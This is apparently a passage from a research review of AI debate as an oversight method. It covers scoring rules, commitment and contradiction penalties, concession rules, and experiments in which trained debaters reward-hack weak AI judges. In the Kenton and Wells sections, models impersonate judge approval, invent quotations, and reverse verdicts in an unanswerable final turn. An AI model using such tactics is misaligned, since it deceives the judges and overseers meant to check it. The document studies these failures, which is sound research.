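where p is the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be the case. If the claim is true, the dishonest debater does better by log₂(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.03. If the claim is false, the honest debater does better by log₂(0.02/0.0001), or about 7.64. On average, the honest debater comes out ahead by

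0.02 × 7.64 − 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.12

The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). It also favours the honest debater, but only slightly.

| | Says 98% | Says 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if the closer figure wins | 2% | 98% |
| Average logarithmic penalty | 0.141 | 0.266 |
| Average Brier penalty | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |

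The choice of proper rule therefore greatly affects how much a debater loses by overclaiming. Overclaiming nearly doubles the average penalty under the logarithmic rule but adds only about 2% under the Brier score. That 2% may be too small to influence training, given everything else that affects a debater's score. Even under the logarithmic rule, the overclaiming debater scores slightly better in 49 debates out of 50 and much worse in the other one, so training has to include enough debates for those rare losses to discourage overclaiming.

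A scoring rule also needs an outcome to score against, and in a debate that outcome is usually the judge's verdict. If the judge gets 5% of true claims and 5% of false claims wrong, a claim that is 98% likely to be true has only a 93.2% chance of being judged true (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05). A debater then maximizes its expected score by reporting 93.2%. The rule rewards accurate predictions of the verdict, which are honest probabilities that the claim is true only to the extent that the judge is right.

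### Writing out the whole argument first

Under all these rules, debaters commit to claims one round at a time, so a debater can invent the later parts of its argument after seeing where the debate is heading. The written-argument proposal that a reader made to Barnes and Christiano would prevent this, because each debater would write out its whole case at the start and the opponent could quote from it.

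The honest debater could then win either by quoting two passages that contradict each other or by quoting one passage and saying that nothing supports it. The dishonest debater would have to answer the second challenge by pointing to supporting sentences already in its text, because it could not add new ones. The judge would read only the quoted passages.

Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, which limits the proposal to problems in MA instead of PSPACE. Arguments grow quickly with depth. If every claim rests on four others, an argument five levels deep contains 1,364 supporting claims, or about 82,000 characters at 60 characters each. An argument ten levels deep contains about 1.4 million claims and 84 million characters. In a recursive debate ten levels deep, the judge sees only four of a debater's claims at each level, or 40 in all.

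Barnes and Christiano point out that if arguments are of manageable length and there is enough computing power to check every step, the developers can have both debaters write out their full arguments and use a model trained to imitate a human checker to check them. They wouldn't need a complicated debate. The written-argument rule would then be useful mainly when the model is unreliable but an opponent can still find the faulty passage.

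The limit was more restrictive in 2020 than it is now. A language model can write 82,000 characters in a few minutes, which the people in the physics debates could not have done for every puzzle. Debate between real debaters, who have limited computing power, is confined to MA anyway, so the proposal may give up less in practice than the comparison with PSPACE suggests. There appears to be no published experiment in which debaters had to write out their arguments this way.

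### Training with a fixed original answer

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that includes a form of binding. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Reward hacking happens when the model learns to get high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of giving better answers.

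The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The model being trained played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge assessed each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

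In every version with an AI judge, the researchers instructed the judge to pick Alice as the winner if her original answer was right and Bob if it was wrong, whatever either of them wrote afterwards. They also trained a version in which a program compared Alice's answer with the correct one, which shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

| Version | What the judge sees | Could Alice change her answer? | Best accuracy on new problems |
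|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | Solution | No, she has one turn | 72.6% |
| Debate | Solution, criticism | No, she has one turn | 74.7% |
| Debate with rebuttal | Solution, criticism, rebuttal | Yes, but it would not count | No gain over debate in early runs |
| Answer checker | No AI judge | No, she has one turn | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training with no opponent and training with the answer checker (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate's best accuracy really was higher, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also rests on three training runs without an opponent, four with debate and one with the answer checker.

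A larger difference appeared as training continued. Without an opponent, accuracy rose and then fell while the judge's scores kept going up, whereas with debate accuracy stayed near its peak. The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the facts and about 0 when they are unrelated to them. This is more informative than the share of correct verdicts, because most solutions were correct and a judge who accepted almost all of them would be right about three-quarters of the time. The coefficient fell steadily without an opponent and held up much longer with one.

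Transcripts show what fooled the judge. In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice, trained without an opponent, answered 128 instead of the correct 704. She had assumed that the ninth letter would arrive after the eighth was typed and go straight to the top of the pile, but it could have arrived at other times or already been typed. Her solution also included made-up remarks in which Bob and the judge approved of it, and the real judge accepted her answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions used this kind of impersonation.

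None of this shows that holding Alice to her original answer helped. The instruction was the same with and without an opponent, so it can't explain the difference between those two versions. Alice also had only one turn in both, so she couldn't have changed her answer even if the judge had allowed it. The instruction could matter only when she wrote a rebuttal.

The effect of a rebuttal is clearest in runs where the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Verdicts were most reliable with a rebuttal, less reliable with criticism alone and least reliable without an opponent. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Here too the judge had the same instruction throughout, so the improvement shows the value of an extra turn. To isolate the rule's effect, the researchers would have had to run the rebuttal version twice,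 telling the judge to rule on Alice's original answer in one case and on her latest answer in the other.

Alice used the rebuttal for more than clarifying the mathematics. With the weak judge, she wrote in capitals and bold type and made accusations against Bob, and Bob invented quotations from her solution. Holding Alice to an answer did not stop either debater from misdescribing what the other had written.

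### A critic who was free to reverse

Wells and colleagues ran a similar training experiment in 2026, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. A proposer solved mathematics problems and a critic responded, with the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B playing both parts. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and a copy of the Qwen model in others. The critic spoke once in the short version, while in the long version the proposer then replied and the critic had the last word. The researchers compared both versions with training without a critic and with training that rewarded correct answers.

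The proposer's accuracy rose in every version. With the weak judge, its final accuracy in both debate versions was between that of the version without a critic and that of the version that rewarded correct answers. With the stronger judge, the versions were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly at the start of training.

But in the long version with the weak judge, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge began rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

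A binding commitment should prevent this sort of reversal. The proposer was bound to its solution because the judge was assessing that one fixed solution, but nothing bound the critic to its first opinion. If the critic had been required to state a verdict in its first turn, and had lost whenever it changed that verdict, it could not have reversed itself at the end. But it could still have condemned every solution from the start, and it had an incentive to do so because it gained whenever the judge rejected a solution.

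No run tested such a rule or removed the existing features one at a time. The reported runs used a single random seed (one starting point for the random parts of training), and the researchers put more work into the debate instructions than into those for the version without a critic. The experiment is better evidence that critics learn to exploit a final turn than that debate improves solutions.

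### Recursive debate with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models using prover-estimator debate, a recursive format that binds the estimator to a probability for every subclaim before the prover reveals which one it will pursue.

The questions came from QuALITY, the dataset of questions about long texts that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues had used. The root claim was that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started from Llama-3.2-1B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged whether the final subclaims were true. The researchers trained the estimator to minimise its Brier penalty on those judgments, and rewarded the prover for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

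Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative in the smallest model and near zero in the larger ones. The prover behaved much as it had before training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level.

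An estimator that assigns 50% to every claim is consistent in its commitments, but they contain no information about which claims are true. Its Brier penalty is 0.25 on every claim, true or false. Scoring rules encourage a debater to give more informative estimates only if it can tell true subclaims from false ones, and these models apparently couldn't.

Guan and Hou interpret the failure as a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training, rather than merely a matter of scale. Their experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because they also list other likely causes, any of which might have been enough: small models, shallow debates, unreliable labels for the final subclaims and no direct reward for sensible subclaims. Models that cannot break a claim into relevant parts would probably fail under any recursive rule.

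Guan and Hou describe a baseline, an ordinary recursive debate in which a challenger picks a subclaim to attack instead of giving probabilities. Everything else was to stay the same, so a comparison would have shown what the probabilities contributed. They give no results for the baseline, so the effect of binding the estimator to its figures remains unmeasured.

### What binding costs an honest debater

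A debater defending the right answer can still make mistakes. Suppose an honest debater gets 2% of its subclaims wrong and writes four per round for five rounds. The probability that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of its debates contain at least one mistake. Under the 2019 rules, the dishonest debater can choose which challenged objection to pursue, and would probably choose the one about the mistake. The honest debater could repair its argument by ceding that objection, but a rule that bound it to every subclaim without that option would force it to defend the mistake or lose.

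Kenton and colleagues' version with a rebuttal puts Alice in this position over her final answer. If Bob finds an error, correcting it gains her nothing, because the judge has to rule on her original answer. Alice's instructions are to argue against the criticism as hard as she can, and the judge is told that she will defend her original solution even if it is wrong. This makes sense for training, where the aim is for her to get the answer right the first time, but a person who wants to know the answer would rather have the correction.

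Stated probabilities raise the same difficulty. An honest debater says 98%, then reads an objection that lowers its confidence to 60%. Its expected logarithmic penalty is about 0.97 if it can revise the figure and about 2.28 if it can't, even though both estimates were honest. Knowing this, a debater might start with a lower figure than it believes, to leave room for objections it hasn't yet heard.

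Requiring tightly structured answers can also make solutions less accurate. Kenton and colleagues had Alice present her solution in short numbered steps, without an opponent, so that the judge could check one step at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and later fell faster. The researchers suspect that keeping to the format took effort away from the mathematics, but they did not examine the transcripts in detail.

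A dishonest debater can often satisfy a binding rule by being vague. When Barnes and colleagues tried getting debaters to commit to specific claims in advance, the dishonest ones frequently left themselves enough room to interpret a claim later in whatever way suited them. For example, a debater who commits to "The iceberg's displacement increases" is bound only to that sentence, which has several meanings. A more exact claim is easier for the opponent to attack, so the format rewards ambiguous wording.

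Raising the 250-character limit would give honest debaters space to define their terms, but it would also help debaters who win by writing more. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited him to between 50 and 150 words. They acknowledge that this limit can leave a critic without enough space to explain a subtle error.

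## Penalties for contradiction and lying

A binding commitment has little effect unless the debater is penalized for breaking it. There are three ways to impose a penalty, and each requires a different kind of proof.

| Rule | What someone has to show | Cost to the debater |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | It seems to have contradicted itself | The judge gives its other statements less weight |
| Inconsistency penalty | Two of its statements can't both be true | It loses the debate, or points |
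| Fine for lying | One of its statements is false | It loses points or money |

Suppose a dishonest debater says in round one that cloth masks stop as many particles as surgical masks, and in round three that cloth masks let more through but people wear them for longer. A judge who knows nothing about masks can see that these statements conflict, and can distrust the debater or rule against it. But someone has to know the filtration figures to penalize the first statement as false. Developers can use questions with known answers in training, but the questions that make debate necessary have no known answers.

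Penalties for contradiction and for lying also apply to different debaters. A debater that repeats the same lie throughout avoids the penalty for contradiction, while an honest debater that corrects a mistake incurs it.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

OpenAI instructed judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A judge who catches a debater in a lie therefore rules against that debater, and can accept any claim that both debaters accept. The judge then doesn't have to weigh two complete cases, which can be much harder than spotting a lie.

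The assumption will often be false, since both debaters may lie. Barnes and colleagues defend it with an argument about incentives. Suppose that an honest debater beats any dishonest strategy more than half the time, and that two copies of a model debate each other, each free to be honest. If the model lies in 40% of its debates, and honesty beats lying 60% of the time, then a copy that switches to complete honesty wins

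0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 54%

of its debates, because it beats the lying version 60% of the time and the honest version half the time. A copy can always gain by switching in this way until neither lies at all. What the judge does when both debaters lie makes no difference to this argument, because optimal debaters would be honest.

The argument holds only if honesty beats every dishonest strategy, including those nobody has tried. It also describes where training should end without showing that training can get there. Barnes and colleagues worry that a judge might reward complete honesty without rewarding a debater for being less dishonest. For example, a debater that cuts its lies from ten to five could still do no better against another liar. Because training usually proceeds by small improvements, it might never find the honest strategy that would win.

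A reader of their report replied that the rule might reward partial improvement after all. If many debates end when one debater catches the other in a lie, the more frequent liar will tend to be caught first. Suppose that in 20% of rounds Alice tells a lie that Bob can expose, and in 10% Bob tells one that Alice can expose. In any round, the chance is 18% that only Alice is caught, 8% that only Bob is, and 2% that both are. Among debates that end this way, only Alice is caught in about 64% and only Bob in about 29%. Bob therefore benefits from lying less often than Alice, even though neither is honest.

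But this rewards a debater for telling fewer lies that its opponent can expose, and it can also do that by lying more skilfully. If Bob lied in 40% of rounds and Alice could expose only a quarter of his lies, he would have the same advantage while lying twice as often as she does. The reader also noted that much depends on whether judges reward a debater for being right about minor points. A debater caught in a contradiction will start arguing that the point is irrelevant.

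### How well contradictions expose false claims

*LM vs LM* used language models from 2022 and 2023. The examiner model could ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before declaring a claim correct or incorrect. For example, one model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera but named Hymenaeus under questioning, so the examiner rejected the claim.

The researchers took 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions (queries from real users), TriviaQA (trivia), and LAMA and PopQA (simple facts turned into questions). They compared the method with asking a model whether it was sure, letting it answer "I don't know" (with or without examples), and using the probability it had assigned to its answer.

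They scored each method by precision, the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall, the share of false claims that the method rejected. F1 combines the two and is 100 for a perfect method. These are the results when GPT-3 both asked and answered the questions.

| Collection | Claims that were correct | F1, best simpler method | F1, questioning | False claims rejected | Correct claims rejected (approx.) |
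|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 79.8% | 56.2 | 74.1 | 69.9% | 5% |
| TriviaQA | 74.2% | 60.1 | 72.1 | 64.6% | 5% |
| Natural Questions | 50.1% | 63.4 | 68.5 | 66.6% | 28% |
| PopQA | 43.9% | 64.9 | 72.2 | 69.1% | 29% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. In LAMA, about 202 of 1,000 claims were false, and the examiner rejected 69.9% of them, or 141. Its precision was 78.8%, meaning that 78.8% of the claims it rejected were false, so it rejected about 179 claims in total, including 38 of the 798 correct ones.

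Questioning exposed about two-thirds of the false claims in every collection. But on the two collections where GPT-3 answered fewer questions correctly, the examiner also rejected more than a quarter of the correct claims. A penalty based on such verdicts would often punish an honest debater on an unfamiliar subject. A rejection also doesn't prove a contradiction, because the examiner could rely on its own judgment that a claim was doubtful, and the researchers counted inconclusive examinations (9% of GPT-3's) as rejections.

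The method also worked when the two models were different. When ChatGPT questioned the smaller LLaMA-7B, it beat the best simpler method by about 7 to 20 F1 points.

On Natural Questions, a single examination with follow-up questions scored an F1 of 68.5, compared with 68.3 without them, so the questions added almost nothing. On the other datasets, they added between 0.4 and 3.9 points. The researchers credit the questions with a large part of the method's success because removing them lowered F1 on Natural Questions from 78.0 to 68.3, but the 78.0 comes from a majority vote over three examinations.

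Cross-examination failed mainly when a model's false claims were consistent with one another. In one case, the model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When questioned, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. Both answers are true of a cube, but an octahedron has six vertices with four edges at each. The researchers read 96 examinations and found false answers to the examiner's questions in about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim, compared with about half of those where it had rejected one. In a debate, an opponent who knows the shape can give the right number. Looking for contradictions is more useful when the opponent can't refute a claim directly.

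In another test, the researchers had the models write deliberately false answers, such as a claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica. GPT-3 rejected 66% to 98% of its own false answers, depending on the collection, and ChatGPT rejected 84% to 98%. These rates are encouraging, but here too the questioned model gained nothing by defending its answer.

In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to write better follow-up questions about a model's explanation of its answer. Their system breaks the original question and the explanation into short statements, then looks for statements that connect. A language model turns these into yes-or-no questions, each with the answer a consistent model should give.

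In their example, one person at a charity dinner donates items for auction and another hands out flyers. When asked who was giving, a model chose the person with the flyers, although its explanation said the other person was "giving items". The system then asks, "Is donating items giving?" Answering yes would contradict the model's choice.

Annotators gave top marks to 45% of the questions from the best version of this system, compared with 38% from the best version that used only a language model. But these figures come from about 40 and 60 questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The system also failed to produce a usable question 30% of the time, compared with 7% for the language model alone. Among the usable questions, 64% of the system's received top marks, compared with 41% of the language model's. A debater could benefit from this trade-off, since it can discard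 failed attempts and ask only its best questions. But Villa and colleagues did not test whether better questions expose more false answers.

### Fines for lying

Economists and political scientists have directly studied fines for lying. Lupia (2004) describes a model from his earlier work with McCubbins in which a speaker advises a listener who has to choose between two options. The listener doesn't know which option is better for her, whether the speaker knows, or whether the speaker wants her to choose well. An extension adds a fine for false statements and a chance that someone will check them. If the fine is large enough, the speaker never has a reason to lie, so the listener can trust the advice.

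In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested these ideas with 324 students. The students had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a mathematics problem from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They earned 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank. Students in the control group worked alone, while those in the other groups first heard from two "experts", fellow students who had seen the correct answer.

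One expert earned 50 cents for each listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each one who answered incorrectly. The other expert's payments were the reverse. Listeners knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which expert wanted them to be right. In the basic version, each expert only named an answer and could lie freely.

Other versions fined both experts $1, $5 or $15 for a false statement. In some, the experimenter checked the statements either every time or half the time and replaced any false ones before the listeners heard them. The experimenter sometimes also fined an expert caught lying. In another version, the experts exchanged reasons.

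There were usually 11 listeners. The hostile expert gained 50 cents for each listener who chose the wrong answer and lost 50 cents for each who chose the right one, so a lie earned $1 for each listener it switched from right to wrong. Even a lie that misled all 11 would earn only $11, so lying was always unprofitable under the $15 fine. Under the $1 fine, a lie was profitable if it misled at least two listeners.

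| Condition | Change in true statements, compared with no fine | Change in correct answers, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, no fine | Not applicable | +14 points |
| $15 fine | +44 points | +56 points |
| $5 fine | +45 points | +50 points |
| $1 fine | +41 points | +51 points |
| Always checked, no fine | +22 points | +54 points |
| Checked half the time, no fine | +5 points | +23 points |
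| Checked half the time, $1 fine if caught | +41 points | +46 points |
| Checked half the time, $2 fine if caught | +35 points | +40 points |
| Experts exchange reasons, no fine | −11 points | +44 points |

These are regression estimates that count blank answers as not correct. The changes of +22, +5 and −11 points in true statements are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, as is the 14-point gain from hearing two experts without a fine.

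The $1 fine made experts about as truthful as the $15 fine, even though lying could still be profitable. Some people may dislike lying, or losing money for it, enough that a small fine deters them. Unless its developers have given it a similar aversion, a model trained to win would learn to lie whenever the gain exceeds the expected fine. The small fine's effect on people is therefore poor evidence of how large a penalty an AI debater would need.

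In the experiments, the experimenter already knew every answer, so nobody had to infer a lie from a contradiction, and no truthful expert was fined by mistake. This spared the listeners the hardest part of the problem, which is telling which statements are false. Even checking only half the statements requires someone who can do that.

Fines worked mostly by getting the hostile expert to give the correct answer too, so listeners heard it twice and didn't have to decide between two arguments. They treated agreement as a sign of truth, as judges following the OpenAI instruction would. Even without a fine, hearing two true statements raised the chance of a correct answer by 37 percentage points. Relying on agreement was safe because both experts lied on only two occasions in that condition. Two copies of one AI model are more likely to make the same mistake, and then their agreement would mislead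 the judge.

The condition most like AI debate was the exchange of reasons. Each expert had three chances to give a reason and respond to the other, and neither could change its first answer. The hostile expert always lied and the other always told the truth, yet correct answers rose by 44 points. No version of the experiment let experts change their answers, so it can't show whether binding them helped.

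Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, reanalysed the same experiments by problem difficulty and by the students' mathematical ability. A problem counted as hard if fewer than half the students working alone got it right. The table gives estimated average earnings per problem, in cents.

| Condition | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 29 | 2 |
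| Two experts, no fine | 25 | 13 |
| $15 fine | 53 | 40 |
| $1 fine | 44 | 36 |
| Always checked, no fine | 45 | 38 |
| Checked half the time, no fine | 50 | −9 |
| Checked half the time, $1 fine if caught | 35 | 43 |
| Checked half the time, $2 fine if caught | 45 | 14 |
| Experts exchange reasons, no fine | 45 | 12 |

Exchanging reasons helped far less with hard problems than a fine did. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that most listeners couldn't follow the reasons, or that the experts accused each other of lying. Under a fine, listeners didn't have to follow any reasoning, because both experts usually gave the correct answer. This result is discouraging for debate, which is meant for questions that the judge finds hard.

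On hard problems, checking half the statements without a fine appears to have been worse than giving no advice. Perhaps listeners trusted the statements more because someone might have checked them, while the hostile expert lost nothing by lying. But some of these estimates are clearly unreliable. The estimate for the $15 fine on easy problems exceeds the 50 cents available, and there is no obvious reason for a $2 fine to work so much worse than a $1 fine on hard problems.

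In the 2009 analysis, weaker students earned much more with a $1 fine, at 28 cents per problem compared with 9 cents working alone. The analysis also concludes that fines closed the gap between stronger and weaker students, but this is less well supported. Stronger students earned 7 cents more per problem than weaker students when working alone and 4 cents more with a $1 fine. The uncertainty range for the second figure is 7 cents less to 16 cents more, so the original gap could have remained.

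In related experiments, advice helped more when listeners had some reason to trust it. *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?* (Boudreau, 2007) found that a single adviser consistently helped both stronger and weaker students only when the adviser's incentives were clear. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) studied two-part messages in which only one part could be verified. Receivers did better with these messages than with ones that nobody could verify. A judge may therefore benefit from checking part of an argument, but someone still has to know how to check that part.

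### When honest debaters slip

Without an answer key, a penalty has to rely on contradictions, and honest debaters sometimes contradict themselves. Suppose each copy of an honest debater has a 5% chance of contradicting what the debater has said. If five fresh copies each answer one question, at least one will contradict the debater in about 23% of debates. Under a rule that any contradiction loses the debate, the honest debater could lose all of these. The rule can still improve verdicts overall if dishonest debaters contradict themselves much more often. To see how much more often, suppose that judges are right in 75% of debates without the rule, and that each debater faces five questions. If only one debater contradicts itself, it loses. Otherwise, the judge decides as before.

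| Dishonest debater's slips per answer | Chance of catching it | Wrong verdicts with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 34% |
| 10% | 41% | 27% |
| 20% | 67% | 18% |
| 50% | 97% | 7% |

Without the rule, 25% of verdicts are wrong, so the rule doesn't help when a dishonest debater contradicts itself only twice as often as an honest one. It starts to reduce errors when the dishonest debater contradicts itself in more than about 12% of its answers.

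The difference between the debaters must be larger when the judge is more accurate. Judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates were 84% accurate, which raises the break-even point to about 17%. The calculation assumes that slips are independent and are no more common in debates the judge would have got wrong.

Asking more copies the same question can prevent many mistaken penalties. The rules might require the opponent to get the same contradiction from a second copy, or from at least two of three copies. The next table shows the chance that a debater is penalized after five such questions.

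| Slips per answer | Any slip counts | Two copies out of two | Two copies out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 41% | 5% | 13% |
| 20% | 67% | 18% | 42% |
| 50% | 97% | 76% | 97% |

Requiring the same contradiction from two copies out of three protects honest debaters well and still catches a debater that contradicts itself half the time, but it misses more than half of those that slip on 20% of their answers. Under the same assumptions as before, it still produces fewer wrong verdicts than counting every slip, with the rate falling from 18% to 16% when the dishonest debater slips on 20% of answers and from 27% to 24% when it slips on 10%. Requiring the same contradiction from both of two copies is safer for honest debaters but misses most dishonest ones.

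Repeating a question can't correct a mistake that every copy of a debater makes. If a badly worded question confuses an honest debater, most of its copies may misread it the same way, and the majority answer would make the contradiction look deliberate. *LM vs LM* provides some evidence of this problem. It also ran each examination three times and took the majority verdict. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the share of correct claims that GPT-3 rejected fell from about 28% to 20%. On the two easier datasets it stayed at about 5%, whereas independent errors would have brought it below 1%, so the examiner must have been wrong about many of the same claims each time.

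The judge could also ignore contradictions that don't affect the answer. If four-fifths of an honest debater's slips concern minor details, the chance of wrongly penalizing it over five questions falls from 23% to about 5%. But a dishonest debater will say that all its contradictions are minor, and a judge who doesn't understand the subject may believe it.

A recursive debate could make this easier by counting only contradictions about the final disputed claim. The opponent would have to explain how each of the two statements affects that claim, which is easier than showing whether the whole argument still holds. This rule would not penalize lies in earlier rounds, including those that helped steer the debate towards a claim the dishonest debater could defend. The judge could also look for a pattern of small inconsistencies instead of a single large one, as in the check over several steps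 that Holland and colleagues propose.

Deducting points is less drastic than ending the debate, but the penalty has to be large enough that lying lowers a debater's expected score. If a lie adds 20 points to that score and the opponent exposes half of such lies, the penalty has to be more than 40 points. At 40 points, an honest debater with a 23% chance of being penalized by mistake would lose about 9 points per debate on average. If the contradiction had to come from two of three copies, the average loss would be about 1.4 points, but the opponent would expose fewer lies, so the penalty would have to rise.

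Like binding commitments, all of these penalties reward vague answers, so even a debater defending the correct answer might learn to avoid giving figures and definitions.

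## Letting debaters concede, choose a side or leave a question undecided

Binding commitments and penalties for contradiction can both give a debater a reason to keep defending a mistake. Researchers have proposed several concession rules that let a debater admit a mistake with a smaller penalty, along with rules that let a debater choose its side or let the judge decline to decide.

| What the rules allow | Who decides | What happens next |
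|---|---|---|
| Ceding an objection | The debater whose claim is under attack | The objection becomes part of the claim and the debate can continue |
| Conceding the debate | Either debater | The opponent's answer wins |
| Choosing a side | One or both debaters, before arguing | The opponent takes the other side or, in some versions, may agree |
| Leaving the question undecided | The judge | Neither answer wins |

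### What a debater gains by conceding

In an ordinary debate, a debater who concedes gets the same score as one who argues to the end and loses. Conceding therefore gains it nothing, while continuing to argue leaves some chance that the judge will make a mistake. A debater trained only to win should keep arguing until the turns run out, even if it knows its answer is wrong.

To change this, conceding has to cost less than losing. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a concession −c. A debater whose chance of winning is p can expect an average of

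p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

from arguing on. It does better to concede when −c is larger than this, which means when

p < (1 − c)/2

For c = 0.5, the debater should concede when its chance of winning is below 25%. If the penalty for conceding equals the penalty for losing (c = 1), the threshold is zero and the debater never concedes. If there is no penalty for conceding, it concedes whenever it is more likely to lose than to win.

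However, p is the chance that the judge will side with the debater, not the chance that the debater is right. Suppose the judge has believed a lie and the honest debater has only a 20% chance of winning. Continuing to argue has an expected score of −0.6, while conceding scores −0.5, so the honest debater concedes. This makes the wrong verdict certain, when it would otherwise have been 80% likely.

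Whether the rule helps overall depends on how often this happens. Suppose the honest debater wins 90% of the time when the judge has followed the argument and 20% of the time when the judge has been misled. If both debaters know their chances and c = 0.5, the one more likely to lose will concede.

| Debates with a misled judge | Wrong verdicts without concession | Wrong verdicts with concession |
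|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 10% |
| 20% | 24% | 20% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |

Letting debaters concede removes the judge's occasional errors, much as asking the same judge many times and taking the majority verdict would. If the judge is usually wrong about a question, concession doesn't correct the error and also removes the small chance of a correct verdict.

If a debater gets +1 when its opponent concedes, their scores add up to 0.5 instead of zero. Two copies of one model could then learn to take turns conceding immediately, each averaging 0.25 per debate. Giving the debater only +0.5 removes that incentive, but a debater with a 90% chance of winning expects 0.8 from a full debate, which is more than it gets from a concession. It would therefore gain by hiding its best evidence until its opponent no longer has time to concede.

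### What a ceded objection tells the judge

In the OpenAI team's recursive format, a debater can cede an objection without giving up the debate. The team never settled what a judge should infer from this. When a debate ended with no objection still in dispute, the team told judges to consider that the debaters had ceded every objection and raised no others. The team was fairly sure this was the wrong way to reason, because debaters may cede or object for tactical reasons.

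In the team's example, the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning. It gains by making any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding, whether or not it believes the objection. The honest debater gains by challenging the objection only if this gives it a better chance of winning than ceding.

Suppose the objection is false, but the judge would accept it 15% of the time if the honest debater challenged it. Challenging then gives the honest debater an 85% chance of winning. If ceding what looks like a minor point would leave it with an 88% chance, it will cede. A judge who takes agreement between the debaters as a sign of truth, as the OpenAI instructions recommend, will then believe something false. If the judge instead treats ceding as a serious admission, and ceding would leave the honest debater with only a 60% chance, it will challenge. What the judge should infer and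 what the debaters do therefore depend on each other. The dishonest debater's chances improve in both cases, to 12% if the honest debater cedes and 15% if it challenges.

The rules could let a debater say whether it accepts an objection as true or merely thinks it isn't worth disputing, and judges would count only the first as agreement. But a dishonest debater would call every objection it couldn't answer trivial, and the judge would again have to work out which objections matter.

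### Demski's payoffs and Shah's objections

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski tried to make conceding attractive on every turn. He assumes that whenever an argument is bad, somebody can explain to the judge what is wrong with it. One debater makes a proposal, and then the two take turns. After each turn, the judge assesses the new statement as if nobody were going to refute it. A debater who seems to refute the previous statement gains one point, and its opponent loses two. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing scores zero. Points add up across turns, and the debate may stop at random after any of them.

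In his example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gains a point and the first loses two. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. This convinces the judge again, and the second AI concedes, which leaves both on −1.

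The two-point loss is meant to stop a beaten debater from lying. Suppose a debater has no honest reply left. If it lies convincingly, it gains a point, then loses L points if the debate continues and its opponent exposes the lie. With e for the chance that the debate stops first, and r for the chance that the opponent succeeds if it doesn't, the lie is worth

1 − L × (1 − e) × r

on average, ignoring later turns. Conceding is worth zero. If e is 10% and the opponent always exposes lies, a lie is worth +0.1 when L = 1 and −0.8 when L = 2. With a one-point loss, the debater would always prefer to lie, because it might get the last word. But the two-point loss also fails if the opponent exposes only half of the lies, since a lie is then worth +0.1 again. For e = 10%, the opponent has to expose more than about 56% of them.

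Since earlier points don't affect what the next statement can earn, a debater who has lied once has no special reason to keep lying. Demski also thought that his version would make it easier to penalise lying directly. When debaters have assigned sides, one of them has to defend a wrong answer, so a penalty for lying punishes it for doing what it was assigned to do. If either debater can concede, developers could penalise any lie they detected, including lies found by inspecting a model's internal workings.

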